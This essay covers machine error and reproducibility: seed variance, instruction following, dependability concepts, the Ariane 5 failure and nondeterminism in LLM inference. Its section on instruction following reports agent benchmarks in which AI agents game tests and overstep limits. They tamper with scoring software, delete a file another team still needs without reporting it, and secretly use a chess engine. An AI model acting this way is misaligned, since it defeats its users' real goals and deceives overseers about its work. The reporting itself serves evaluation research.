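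Models with equal scores can still give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues also measured how often models with different seeds chose the same option in multiple-choice tests. They used Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which two models agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. On two sets of science questions, κ settled at about 0.5. If each question has four options and chance agreement is 25%, two models choose the same answer about 62.5% of the time. κ was higher early in training, at about 0.7. The researchers think this was because all the models were still giving the same wrong default answer.

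Such disagreement may not matter to a company that wants a certain average accuracy, but it is likely to matter more to a person whose loan application would be approved by one of two equally accurate models and refused by the other. Buda and colleagues mention this problem as "predictive multiplicity", in which models with equivalent test results contradict each other on individual cases.

Larger models seem to differ less here too. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models assigned to the next token. Early in training, models with different seeds quickly became more alike and then diverged. Larger models later became more alike again, but smaller ones did not. The models agreed more on frequent words and function words, such as "the" or "of", than on rare words and words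 that carry more content.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that a seed can have serious effects. Yang and Park trained 278 small language models that differed only in their initial weights and data order. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code without coordinates, so a model could learn the geography only from the statements.

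Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model, training it further on a narrower task. The model had to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test mixed cities from both groups, and an answer within 10 degrees counted as correct.

After the first stage of training, the models' training errors were within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning, however, their best accuracy on mixed groups of cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 0.30, and 216 did no better than the range that Yang and Park treat as failure. The usual checks would not have identified the best models. Only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest training error were among the best 15. On new questions of the familiar kind, the median model scored 0.89, and models that failed on mixed groups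 often did as well as those that succeeded.

The seed for fine-tuning had much less influence than the seed for the original training, except on borderline models. Yang and Park also combined the initial weights of some runs with the data orders of others. A run's original score did not predict how well its weights or its data order would do in a new combination, so they could not pick out good initial weights to reuse.

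They traced the difference to each model's internal map of cities. In a separate version of the experiment, they supplied the true coordinates to the model's internal calculations, and accuracy on mixed groups rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Shuffled coordinates brought no improvement. Training two poor models to copy a good model's internal states raised their accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27. Training the poor models to imitate its outputs left them at about 0.07, even though the models' outputs already agreed on most of the text.

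Yang and Park designed their artificial world of cities so that the right internal map would matter a great deal, and the spread in ordinary language models may be much smaller. But they repeated the copying experiment with two sizes of the Pythia language models that van der Wal and colleagues also used. In one case, copying the internal states of a strong run into a weak one raised the weak run's score on two-step reasoning questions from 0.256 to 0.403. This suggests that real language models also form different internal representations when trained from different seeds, and that the difference can affect what they do in unfamiliar cases.

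Yang and Park note that Jordan, too, found that runs with nearly identical performance on familiar data can behave very differently on unfamiliar data. The case that this variance is harmless is therefore strongest when a model is used on the kind of data its developers tested it on. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that fine-tuning large models even several times is expensive, so developers rarely compare seeds at full scale. The models in these experiments are also far smaller than those behind current chatbots.

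The experiments undermine the idea that the developers' instructions settled how a model would behave. Someone could follow the same instructions again, get the same test score, and have a model that behaves differently in situations nobody tested. These differences are between separately trained models. They don't make a released model change its behaviour from day to day, because all its users get the same weights.

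### Whether models follow written instructions

Written instructions look more like what people usually mean by programming, because somebody wrote them on purpose and anyone can compare them with what the model did. But a prompt only makes some next tokens more probable than others. The model doesn't execute it the way a processor executes code. If training has made compliant text very probable, the model will usually comply, but it has no part like Turing's control to guarantee this. A developer's published rules work even less directly, since they affect the model only through its training or through text the developer adds to the prompt.

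Buda and colleagues use the term "instruction miscomputation" for output that conflicts with what the user asked for. When they tested Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, the prompts "A person holding a spoon" and "A person holding a fork" produced realistic pictures of what they had requested. "A person holding a knife" produced cartoonish male characters, one of them a tomato, with wooden spoons instead of knives. Adding "in the kitchen" to the prompt produced realistic people with knives. They suspect that automatic measures against violent or biased images had interfered with the original request.

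If they are right, the system may have failed to follow the user's instruction because it was following the company's. It is difficult to say whether the system acted within its programming without deciding whose instructions take priority.

Such conflicts have more chances to arise with agents, because they take many actions on the way to a goal. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One test measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

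Faisal explains that an agent cheats on the test if it tampers with the software that scores its work, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it shouldn't. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. This freed up space, as the task required, but no sensible person giving that instruction would have wanted it done this way.

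The exact rates are uncertain. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured rate was also 4.1%, so the ranking of models with similar scores may not be reliable. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large for this uncertainty to explain. Even low rates can matter for agents that work all day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's recommendation to aim for a rate "very close to 0%", because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent had a 0.8% chance of cheating at each of 50 independent opportunities, its chance of cheating at least once would be 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%.

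Cheating can violate the purpose of a task without breaking a written rule, so these figures are not quite rates of disobedience. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a definition closer to the text of the instructions. In its evaluations, a model cheats if it goes outside the scope it was given or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench puts a file with the answer within the agent's reach. 24tv.ua's Ukrainian report *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* notes that the instructions did not directly forbid using it. The cheating rates on CheatBench were much higher than Gray Swan's, from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

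Sometimes it is unclear whether an agent has broken an instruction. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra had to play chess against a strong program. The prompt described this as a test of "your ability to play chess". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. Hoang pointed out that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. After Hoang added a definition requiring the moves to come from the model's own reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of 5 attempts. The sample is small, but the change is hard to attribute to chance.

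Ambiguity cannot explain every case. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three versions of the prompt and checked all 1,518 records individually. One version told the models to solve the task legitimately and not to search the internet for the solution. The strictest version, which listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models, adding instructions against cheating sometimes increased it. Models also moved from searching the web to probing the computer system that ran the test.

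*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents that ignored instructions not to cheat even while referring to those instructions in their written reasoning, so losing track of an instruction can't explain every such failure. A processor that reads "go to position 6707" goes there, but a language model can repeat an instruction correctly and then break it, even as the hardware carries out every multiplication involving the model's weights.

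## The view that error means failing the purpose, whatever the code did

Dependability engineers, who work on systems such as aircraft controls and nuclear plants, judge a machine by what its users get from it. By that standard, a language model that doesn't follow a user's instruction has failed that user, even if the processor did all the arithmetic correctly.

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 article by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. It defines a system's function as what people intend the system to do, and its service as the behaviour users perceive. The system fails when its service stops implementing its function. The article deliberately defines failure by the function and not by the written description of it, so a system can meet its specification and still fail, as the thermostat with the warehouse's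 threshold does.

### Fault, error and failure

Avižienis and colleagues use "fault", "error" and "failure" for different stages of one process, though the words mean much the same thing in ordinary speech. A failure is the event in which a system's service becomes incorrect. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong value in memory. A fault is the cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for years until some input or condition activates it.

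In the thermostat whose programmer typed −5 instead of 5, the fault is the minus sign. At 8°C the faulty program and a correct one would both leave the heating off, and at −7°C both would switch it on, so at those temperatures the fault is dormant. It becomes active at 3°C, when the program wrongly computes that the house needs no heating and stores that result, which is the error. If the family were at home and had already turned the heating on by hand, the error would do no harm. In the empty house the heating stays off when it should be on, so the thermostat has failed, even though no pipe has frozen yet.

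When a component fails, the larger system that contains it has a fault. The house's heating system now has a faulty thermostat, and the heating will fail too unless something else compensates.

People can also trace the causes further back. The programmer may have typed the minus sign because he or she was tired, perhaps because the company employed too few programmers. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, note that this tracing could go on indefinitely, and that the concept of a fault "serves to stop recursion". They therefore define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and accept that a repair shop and a developer may settle on different causes. This definition helps with the dispute about the EVE Online update, where Floridi and colleagues placed the fault in the update and de Haas and Houkes also blamed Windows, but nobody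 doubted that several thousand computers had failed.

### Random and systematic failures

Safety standards classify failures by cause. The best-known scheme is in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic systems with safety functions. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes the definitions from the standard's 2010 edition. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from the hardware degrading. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or something similar can eliminate it.

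Ladkin warns that "random" doesn't have its usual statistical meaning here: "It means that your kit breaks." Under the standard, every other failure of a safety-related system counts as systematic.

Engineers can assign rates to random hardware failures. Suppose a company has 10,000 identical sensors and about 50 wear out each year. Nobody can say which sensors will fail next year, but 50 is a good estimate of how many. A systematic failure has no comparable rate of its own, because it depends on how often its triggering condition arises. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, quoting a technical report on safety systems, puts the probability of a systematic failure at 1 when certain conditions are met. The faulty thermostat fails whenever the temperature by the pipes is between −5 and 5°C, so engineers would need a weather record, rather than tests of its components, to estimate how often it will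 fail.

According to the notes Ladkin quotes, repairing a system without modifying it usually leaves the cause of a systematic failure in place, and engineers can trigger such a failure by simulating its cause. This is easy with the thermostat but often hard with large programs. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish "solid" faults, which people can reliably activate, from "elusive" ones, which depend on complicated combinations of internal state and outside requests. They write that most faults left in large, complex software are elusive. An elusive fault may cause failures that come and go, as a loose wire does, so an intermittent failure doesn't prove that the hardware is to blame.

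Trained models are hard to fit into this scheme. If a car's vision model misses a pedestrian and its hardware is sound, the failure is systematic under IEC 61508, but there may be no particular design mistake for engineers to correct. The International Organization for Standardization's document on AI in road vehicles (ISO, 2024) lists "output insufficiencies" as a source of risk alongside systematic errors and random hardware errors. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 also treats some AI software separately. According to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a notice from the British standards body BSI, the draft applies to software in "technology class I" and, with extra requirements from another document, to software in class II. For class III, it states only that engineers can still apply the standard's safety levels to the hardware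 that runs the software.

An identical backup protects against random failures but does little against systematic ones, as with the two databases that ran the same software. Suppose two navigation units each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking during a flight. If they break independently, both will break on 1 flight in 1,000,000. But if their software stops whenever the aircraft exceeds a certain speed, which happens on 1 flight in 1,000, both will stop on 1 flight in 1,000, and adding a third identical unit would not change that.

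Avižienis and colleagues accept that identical copies can help with elusive faults. The system can return to an earlier saved state and try again, and the combination of conditions that caused the failure will often have passed. For solid faults they recommend design diversity, in which the backup performs the same function using a separately designed program. They quote an early version of the idea from Dionysius Lardner, who recommended in 1834 that "separate and independent computers", by which he meant people, should repeat a calculation, preferably "by different methods". Diversity isn't complete protection either, since two teams working separately may both forget the same unusual case.

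### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first launch, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. Its designers had protected it against broken equipment, but the equipment that caused the failure was not broken. The official inquiry's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), reconstructs what happened.

The rocket carried two inertial reference units, which measured its orientation and movement and sent the results to the main computer. Their hardware and software were identical. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the main computer could switch to it immediately if the active unit failed. Their design, particularly the software, was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4.

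Part of this software aligned the unit before launch, and its results meant nothing after lift-off. On earlier models it kept running for a while anyway, so that the launch team could restart a countdown stopped in its last few seconds without repeating the normal alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but its developers kept the software, which ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight. Lions presumes that they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

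During that time the software calculated a value, the horizontal bias, from the rocket's horizontal velocity. It then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value always fitted. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, the value in the standby unit exceeded this range.

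The specification required the unit to respond to any such exception by reporting a failure, storing the details in memory and shutting down its processor. The standby unit did this, and about 0.05 seconds later the active unit did the same for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The main computer treated diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, air pressure tore the boosters from the main stage, and the self-destruct system went off, as it should have.

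The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an exception and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That reasoning was wrong for the horizontal bias. Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check it, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. A ground test that fed the unit simulated signals from the planned flight would have exposed the problem, but the engineers used software models in place of the real units in the full flight simulations.

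Shutting down would have been reasonable if a component had broken, since the other unit would probably still have worked. Lions traces the shutdown rule to a culture within the Ariane programme of dealing only with random hardware failures. But the fault was a design error, and the rule switched off two working units because of a number that the flight didn't need. They could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's orientation.

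It is hard to say whether the fault was the unprotected conversion, the shutdown rule, the needless alignment software or the missing trajectory data, and it might be any of them. Lions attributes the loss to "specification and design errors" without singling one out. The supplier of the units had only followed the specification it was given.

Entropic Thoughts cites Ariane 5, among other cases, to argue that software never fails, and Lions agrees that software "does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system". The two units behaved almost identically and carried out their instructions as written. Later simulations using the flight's trajectory reproduced the chain of events. But the project had assumed that software was correct until shown to be at fault, and the inquiry board recommended that engineers instead assume software is faulty until the best available methods can demonstrate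 that it is correct.

### Is "purpose" too vague?

Everyone agrees that a rocket should not explode, but the purpose of other systems is less clear. Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a candid opinion of a manuscript, gets one, and complains that the chatbot failed because encouragement would have been more useful. Another novelist might make the opposite complaint about a kinder answer. If error means failing the purpose, it seems that any disappointed user can call any output an error.

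Avižienis and colleagues concede part of this. They write that failures can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise a failure only afterwards, from its consequences. A critic could add that this encourages hindsight, because people who know the outcome can revise their account of a purpose to suit their complaint, whereas a written specification is fixed beforehand.

The best reply is that people can agree in advance on how much failure they will accept. Avižienis and colleagues describe a dependability specification, which states the conditions in which the system will operate, the kinds of fault to expect, and how frequent and severe its failures may be. The hospital that requires a model to find 95% of tumours has set a limit of this kind. The model meets the standard if it misses no more than 5 in 100, although each missed tumour is still a failure of service, and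 a serious one for the patient. If a doctor complains that the model missed a broken rib, the hospital can reply that the model was only meant to find tumours.

Such limits have to be realistic. The original requirements for a new American air traffic control system allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, and a new contract in 1994 raised this to five minutes. Avižienis and colleagues cite the three-second limit as an unjustifiably high requirement, which they regard as a fault in the specification. They do not expect any system to be totally reliable, since some faults are unavoidable.

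An agreement made in advance can still leave something out, as the Ariane 5 partners' agreement left out the trajectory, and people then have to judge by the purpose. This weakness affects some systems much more than others. The objection gives no reason to doubt that Ariane 5 failed, or that a thermostat fails if it lets the pipes freeze. It does give a good reason not to count the novelist's complaint as an error unless the novelist had asked for encouragement. Such cases will be common with a general chatbot, because its developers cannot list everything its users might want.

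### Five questions for the evidence

People who hold these three views could agree about every event on Ariane 5's flight and still disagree about whether its computers made a mistake. No experiment can settle how to use the word "mistake". But the views also rest on assumptions about how machines behave and what people can prove about them, and these assumptions raise five questions that evidence can help answer.

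1. Does the same model give the same output twice? The everyday claim implies that it does. But software often picks a language model's next token at random, and small differences in rounding might also change the result.
2. Does the machinery carry out its instructions faithfully? Those who say that a program cannot err are assuming sound hardware, so the practical value of their view depends on how often processors and memory go wrong.
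3. Does good behaviour survive changed conditions? Ariane 4's software worked until engineers put it on a rocket with a different trajectory. A trained model may be at greater risk, because nobody wrote down what it should do with unfamiliar inputs.
4. Are the remaining errors random or systematic? If they vary from run to run, a user can ask again or compare several answers. If they recur, every copy may go wrong together, as the two inertial units did.
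5. Can anyone show that a system never errs? A proof that a program meets its specification might satisfy someone who counts only departures from the specification as errors. It would not satisfy a dependability engineer, and a trained model may have no full specification to meet.

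## Whether the same model gives the same output twice

A chatbot often gives different answers to the same question, partly because the software usually picks tokens at random by design. Switching off the random choice doesn't remove all of the variation, and the most common explanation for the rest is incomplete.

### From scores to a chosen token

The scores that a language model gives to the possible next tokens can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The formula that turns them into probabilities is called softmax:

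*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, *T* is the temperature and exp is the exponential function. The sum covers the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0. At temperature 1 their exponentials are about 7.39, 6.69 and 1, which add up to 15.08. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 49%, 44% and 7%. Other temperatures give different probabilities for the same scores:

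| Temperature | Token with score 2.0 | Token with score 1.9 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| 1 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 45% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | almost 0% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The formula doesn't work at temperature 0 because it would divide by zero. Software treats this setting as a special case and always takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. Hydari and Iqbal note that even an exact tie need not involve chance, since the software typically takes the tied token that comes first in its list.

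At any other temperature, the software draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and uses it to choose the token. In the example at temperature 1, it chooses the first token if the number is below 0.49, the second if it is from 0.49 to about 0.93, and the third if it is higher.

The same seed produces the same draws. If the weights, prompt, settings and numerical conditions also match, two runs will choose the same first token. Their text so far is then identical, so they have the same probabilities for the next token, and so on to the end. Hydari and Iqbal provide a program to demonstrate this with two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small early language model. Both copies sample at temperature 0.8, each with its own generator, and under matching conditions they should write the same 40 tokens.

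Sampling is therefore compatible with determinism, as long as the seed counts as part of the system's internal state.

### Why outputs still differ at temperature 0

The same prompt often gives different text on different runs, even with greedy decoding, which uses no random draws. This happens partly because of how computers add numbers.

Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. As a result, the order of an addition can change its result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company published in September 2025, gives a simple example:

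- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to affect any of the digits the computer keeps for 10²⁰, so it disappears. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in ordinary sums. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1004 down to 1000 each time and ends with 1000. If it adds them in pairs, it gets 1000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, and rounds their sum, 1008, up to 1010. Neither result is the exact answer, 1012, although the computer followed its rounding rule correctly both times.

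Language models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. A GPU that multiplies the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time. The rounding would vary unpredictably if the GPU added numbers in whatever order its parallel calculations finished, as people often assume it does, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that this mostly doesn't happen. Programmers have largely avoided operations that add numbers in order of arrival, and the calculations a language model needs for inference typically include none.

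The order does depend on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and low-level GPU programs called kernels divide up the work according to the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers on a GPU with two processing units. If there is one row, the kernel splits it between the units and calculates (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If there are four rows, it gives each unit whole rows and adds each row from left to right. On the three-digit computer, a user whose row was 1000, 4, 4 and 4 would get 1010 when the server was quiet and 1000 when it was busy.

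Such differences usually affect only the last digits of a score and don't change which token is chosen. But if the top two tokens are nearly tied, a small difference can reverse their order. The model then calculates everything that follows from text that includes the different token, so the two answers can increasingly diverge.

Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server can still be deterministic in one sense, since exactly the same set of simultaneous requests would produce the same outputs again. But a user controls only one of those requests and can't see or repeat the others, which are part of the conditions of execution. The server lacks batch invariance, the property that a request gets the same numerical result whatever other requests are processed with it.

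To measure the effect, the lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights are public, at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

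A repeated calculation usually gives the same result, but there are exceptions. In experiments for *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), an identical rerun on Nvidia's GH200 processor matched the original exactly at only 30% of positions in the text. The researchers traced the differences to one Nvidia routine for attention, the part of a model that combines information from different tokens. Disabling the routine made every position match without slowing decoding. A general setting meant to make the calculations deterministic had not helped.

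Image generators have the same problem. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, tested six of them by creating each picture alone and then as part of a batch, with the same prompt and seed. Exact repeats gave identical pictures, but most models produced a different picture in a batch. None of 100 pictures from Emu3.5 stayed the same, and many changed substantially. One model, HiDream-O1, was unaffected at two of the three levels of numerical precision tested. The new picture was usually as good as the old one, though some pictures with digits or counters were visibly worse.

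### How much the output changes

Numerical precision strongly affects how often answers diverge. Language models commonly use a 16-bit format called BF16, which stores only two or three significant digits. The older FP32 format uses 32 bits and stores about seven. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four language models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes.

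Results varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The standard deviation of its answer length on the same problem averaged about 9,190 tokens in BF16 and zero in FP32.

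The accuracy figure partly reflects the small size of the competition set, which has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points. FP32 still left variation of 0.12 points in accuracy and about 139 tokens in length on that set. Models that answer without long reasoning varied much less in length, by around 211 tokens for one model on the competition problems.

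Yuan and colleagues also looked at the point where two answers to the same question first diverged. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. By the softmax formula, the two scores in the first run differed by about 0.125, close to the 0.1 in the three-token example. Neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32 are also 0.125 apart, so if the scores were in that range, rounding one of them to the next value could have created a tie.

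Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, studied these probabilities directly. They gave questions to four models 50 times each, in batches with other questions, on three types of Nvidia GPU and one from Huawei. They compared the probabilities only up to the point where the texts diverged, so that every comparison used the same preceding text. Most probabilities, including those close to 0 or 1, hardly changed, but those between roughly 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably. The pattern was similar for all the models and GPUs.

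Because of the softmax formula, the same rounding error changes a probability near 50% more than one near 100%. With two tokens, the probability of the first depends only on the difference between their scores. If rounding raises that difference by 0.125, a token at 50% rises to 53.1%, but a token at 99% rises only to 99.1%. Fu and colleagues found that the scores varied by similar amounts whatever the probability.

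They conclude that rounding also matters at higher temperatures, although most earlier studies looked at temperature 0. Rounding can change the output even when the seed is fixed. In the three-token example, a draw of 0.493 selects the second token, because the first token's share ends at 0.490. If rounding raised the first score from 2.00 to 2.02, its share would end at 0.495, and the same draw would select the first token.

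Once two answers to the same request diverge, they rarely return to the same wording. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, generated 512-token answers to 350 requests one at a time, then repeated the requests on a busy server. In the answers they examined, the two versions usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, most differed again almost immediately.

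A change in wording does not always change the answer, however. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature 0 under three levels of server load. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Qwen's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Checking only the average would therefore miss the changed answers, even though a student with one of those 33 problems could have got a different answer at a busier time of day.

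### Making a model repeat itself

A server could avoid the problem by handling one request at a time, but this would waste most of its capacity. Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the kernels so that they add each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the lab's first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The lab had not put much effort into making it faster.

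LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built on the lab's work to add a deterministic mode. Another such program, vLLM, has a similar mode. But these modes can slow every request on the server. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for 11 simultaneous requests in SGLang's normal mode. When just one of those requests needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to about 415 tokens per second.

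Researchers found several methods in 2026 that take less computation. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text in the fast, variable way and then recalculate it in fixed-size blocks. The user receives only the tokens that pass this check. If a token doesn't match, the server goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need to be deterministic can skip the check.

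*MarginGate* (2026) reduces the checking further. Tokens change only in near ties, so the software rechecks a step only if the scores of the top two tokens are close. In tests on two models at temperature 0, this restored identical outputs while rechecking 15% of the steps for one model and 19% for the other.

Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels but always give them work of the same size. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt alone and then generates text in batches of exactly 256 places, filling any empty ones with dummy tokens. It handled 15% to 324% more text per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It suits a server with many requests waiting, because with a single user most of each batch would be dummy tokens.

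Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the server switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the few settings that control this choice. On two models, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. This speed depends on tuning the settings for the expected traffic. In one test, generation took more than four times as long with settings tuned for a different kind of traffic as with the right ones.

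DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it wrote batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference, with minimal loss of speed. The loss of speed was a good reason to accept varying outputs in 2025, but it is now a much weaker one, at least for operators who can tune their own servers.

These methods are guaranteed to give the same output only under certain conditions. Zhao and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover changes in hardware, software version or number format, and Xin and colleagues guarantee a match only within one deployment with the same settings. Different GPUs can round differently even when the batch is the same. Conde and colleagues found that moving one image model to another type of GPU changed its pictures about as much as batching did.

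Besides batch size, the way a single server processes a prompt can also vary. The software may split a long prompt into pieces, or reuse calculations stored from an earlier request that began with the same words. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore proposed a stricter definition of deterministic inference in *Vosti*. For a fixed model and set-up, two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state must get exactly the same scores and tokens at every position that both runs reach.

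Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of two versions each of vLLM and SGLang against this standard. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four versions passed every test. In the fourth, a version of SGLang, the scores calculated while the model was writing a text matched those calculated when it received the same text all at once in only 3 of 384 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, all four versions had mismatches in every category. They say the mismatches show the limits of what the modes cover and are not necessarily bugs.

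Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, gave matching results in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. They also wrote a computer-checked proof that Vosti meets their definition, given certain assumptions about the software underneath. Vosti was faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than SGLang's. They stress that their definition doesn't require the scores to be right.

### What a seed cannot fix

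Repeating a model's output is even harder when the model is part of an agent. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that receives a complaint about a refund. Suppose the model's scores for its next action are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for passing the case to a person, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for refusing. At temperature 1, softmax gives these actions probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%.

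A different token may only change the wording in a chat, but it can change what an agent does. If one run looks up the order and another passes the case to a person, the two runs receive different information, which goes into the text for their next step. A small difference in a database query can matter just as much. An agent that searches for customers whose status is "active" will get a different list from one that searches for "active" or "pending".

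Hydari and Iqbal separate the layers at which two runs of an agent can come to differ:

| Layer | What may differ between runs | What helps to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of token | The pseudo-random draw | The same seed, text and settings |
| Running the model | The batch, the rounding or the version of the model | Control over the servers, which customers of an online service rarely have |
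| Text given to the model | Retrieved documents, stored memories or available tools | A saved copy of the full text |
| Program around the model | Retries, time limits or the way it interprets the output | The same program, rules and timing |
| Tools and surroundings | Databases, web pages, files, the clock or people's replies | Recorded or simulated results |
| Practical outcome | The refund, report or code change that follows | No direct control; people have to trace and measure whole runs |

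A seed fixes only the pseudo-random draws in the first row. It can't prevent a web page from changing or a tool from timing out. If an agent checks a delivery on Monday and again on Wednesday, the parcel may have arrived in between, and the agent should then give a different answer. Hydari and Iqbal therefore recommend taking "temperature zero" to mean only that the software is not deliberately sampling. An agent at temperature zero can still succeed on one run and fail on the next.

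Hydari and Iqbal suggest finding out why two runs differed by saving everything the agent received and did, then replaying the run with the recorded tool results. If the replay takes a different path despite identical inputs and tool results, the cause lies in the model or its servers. If it takes the same path, something in the agent's environment probably changed between the original runs.

### Whether determinism is desirable

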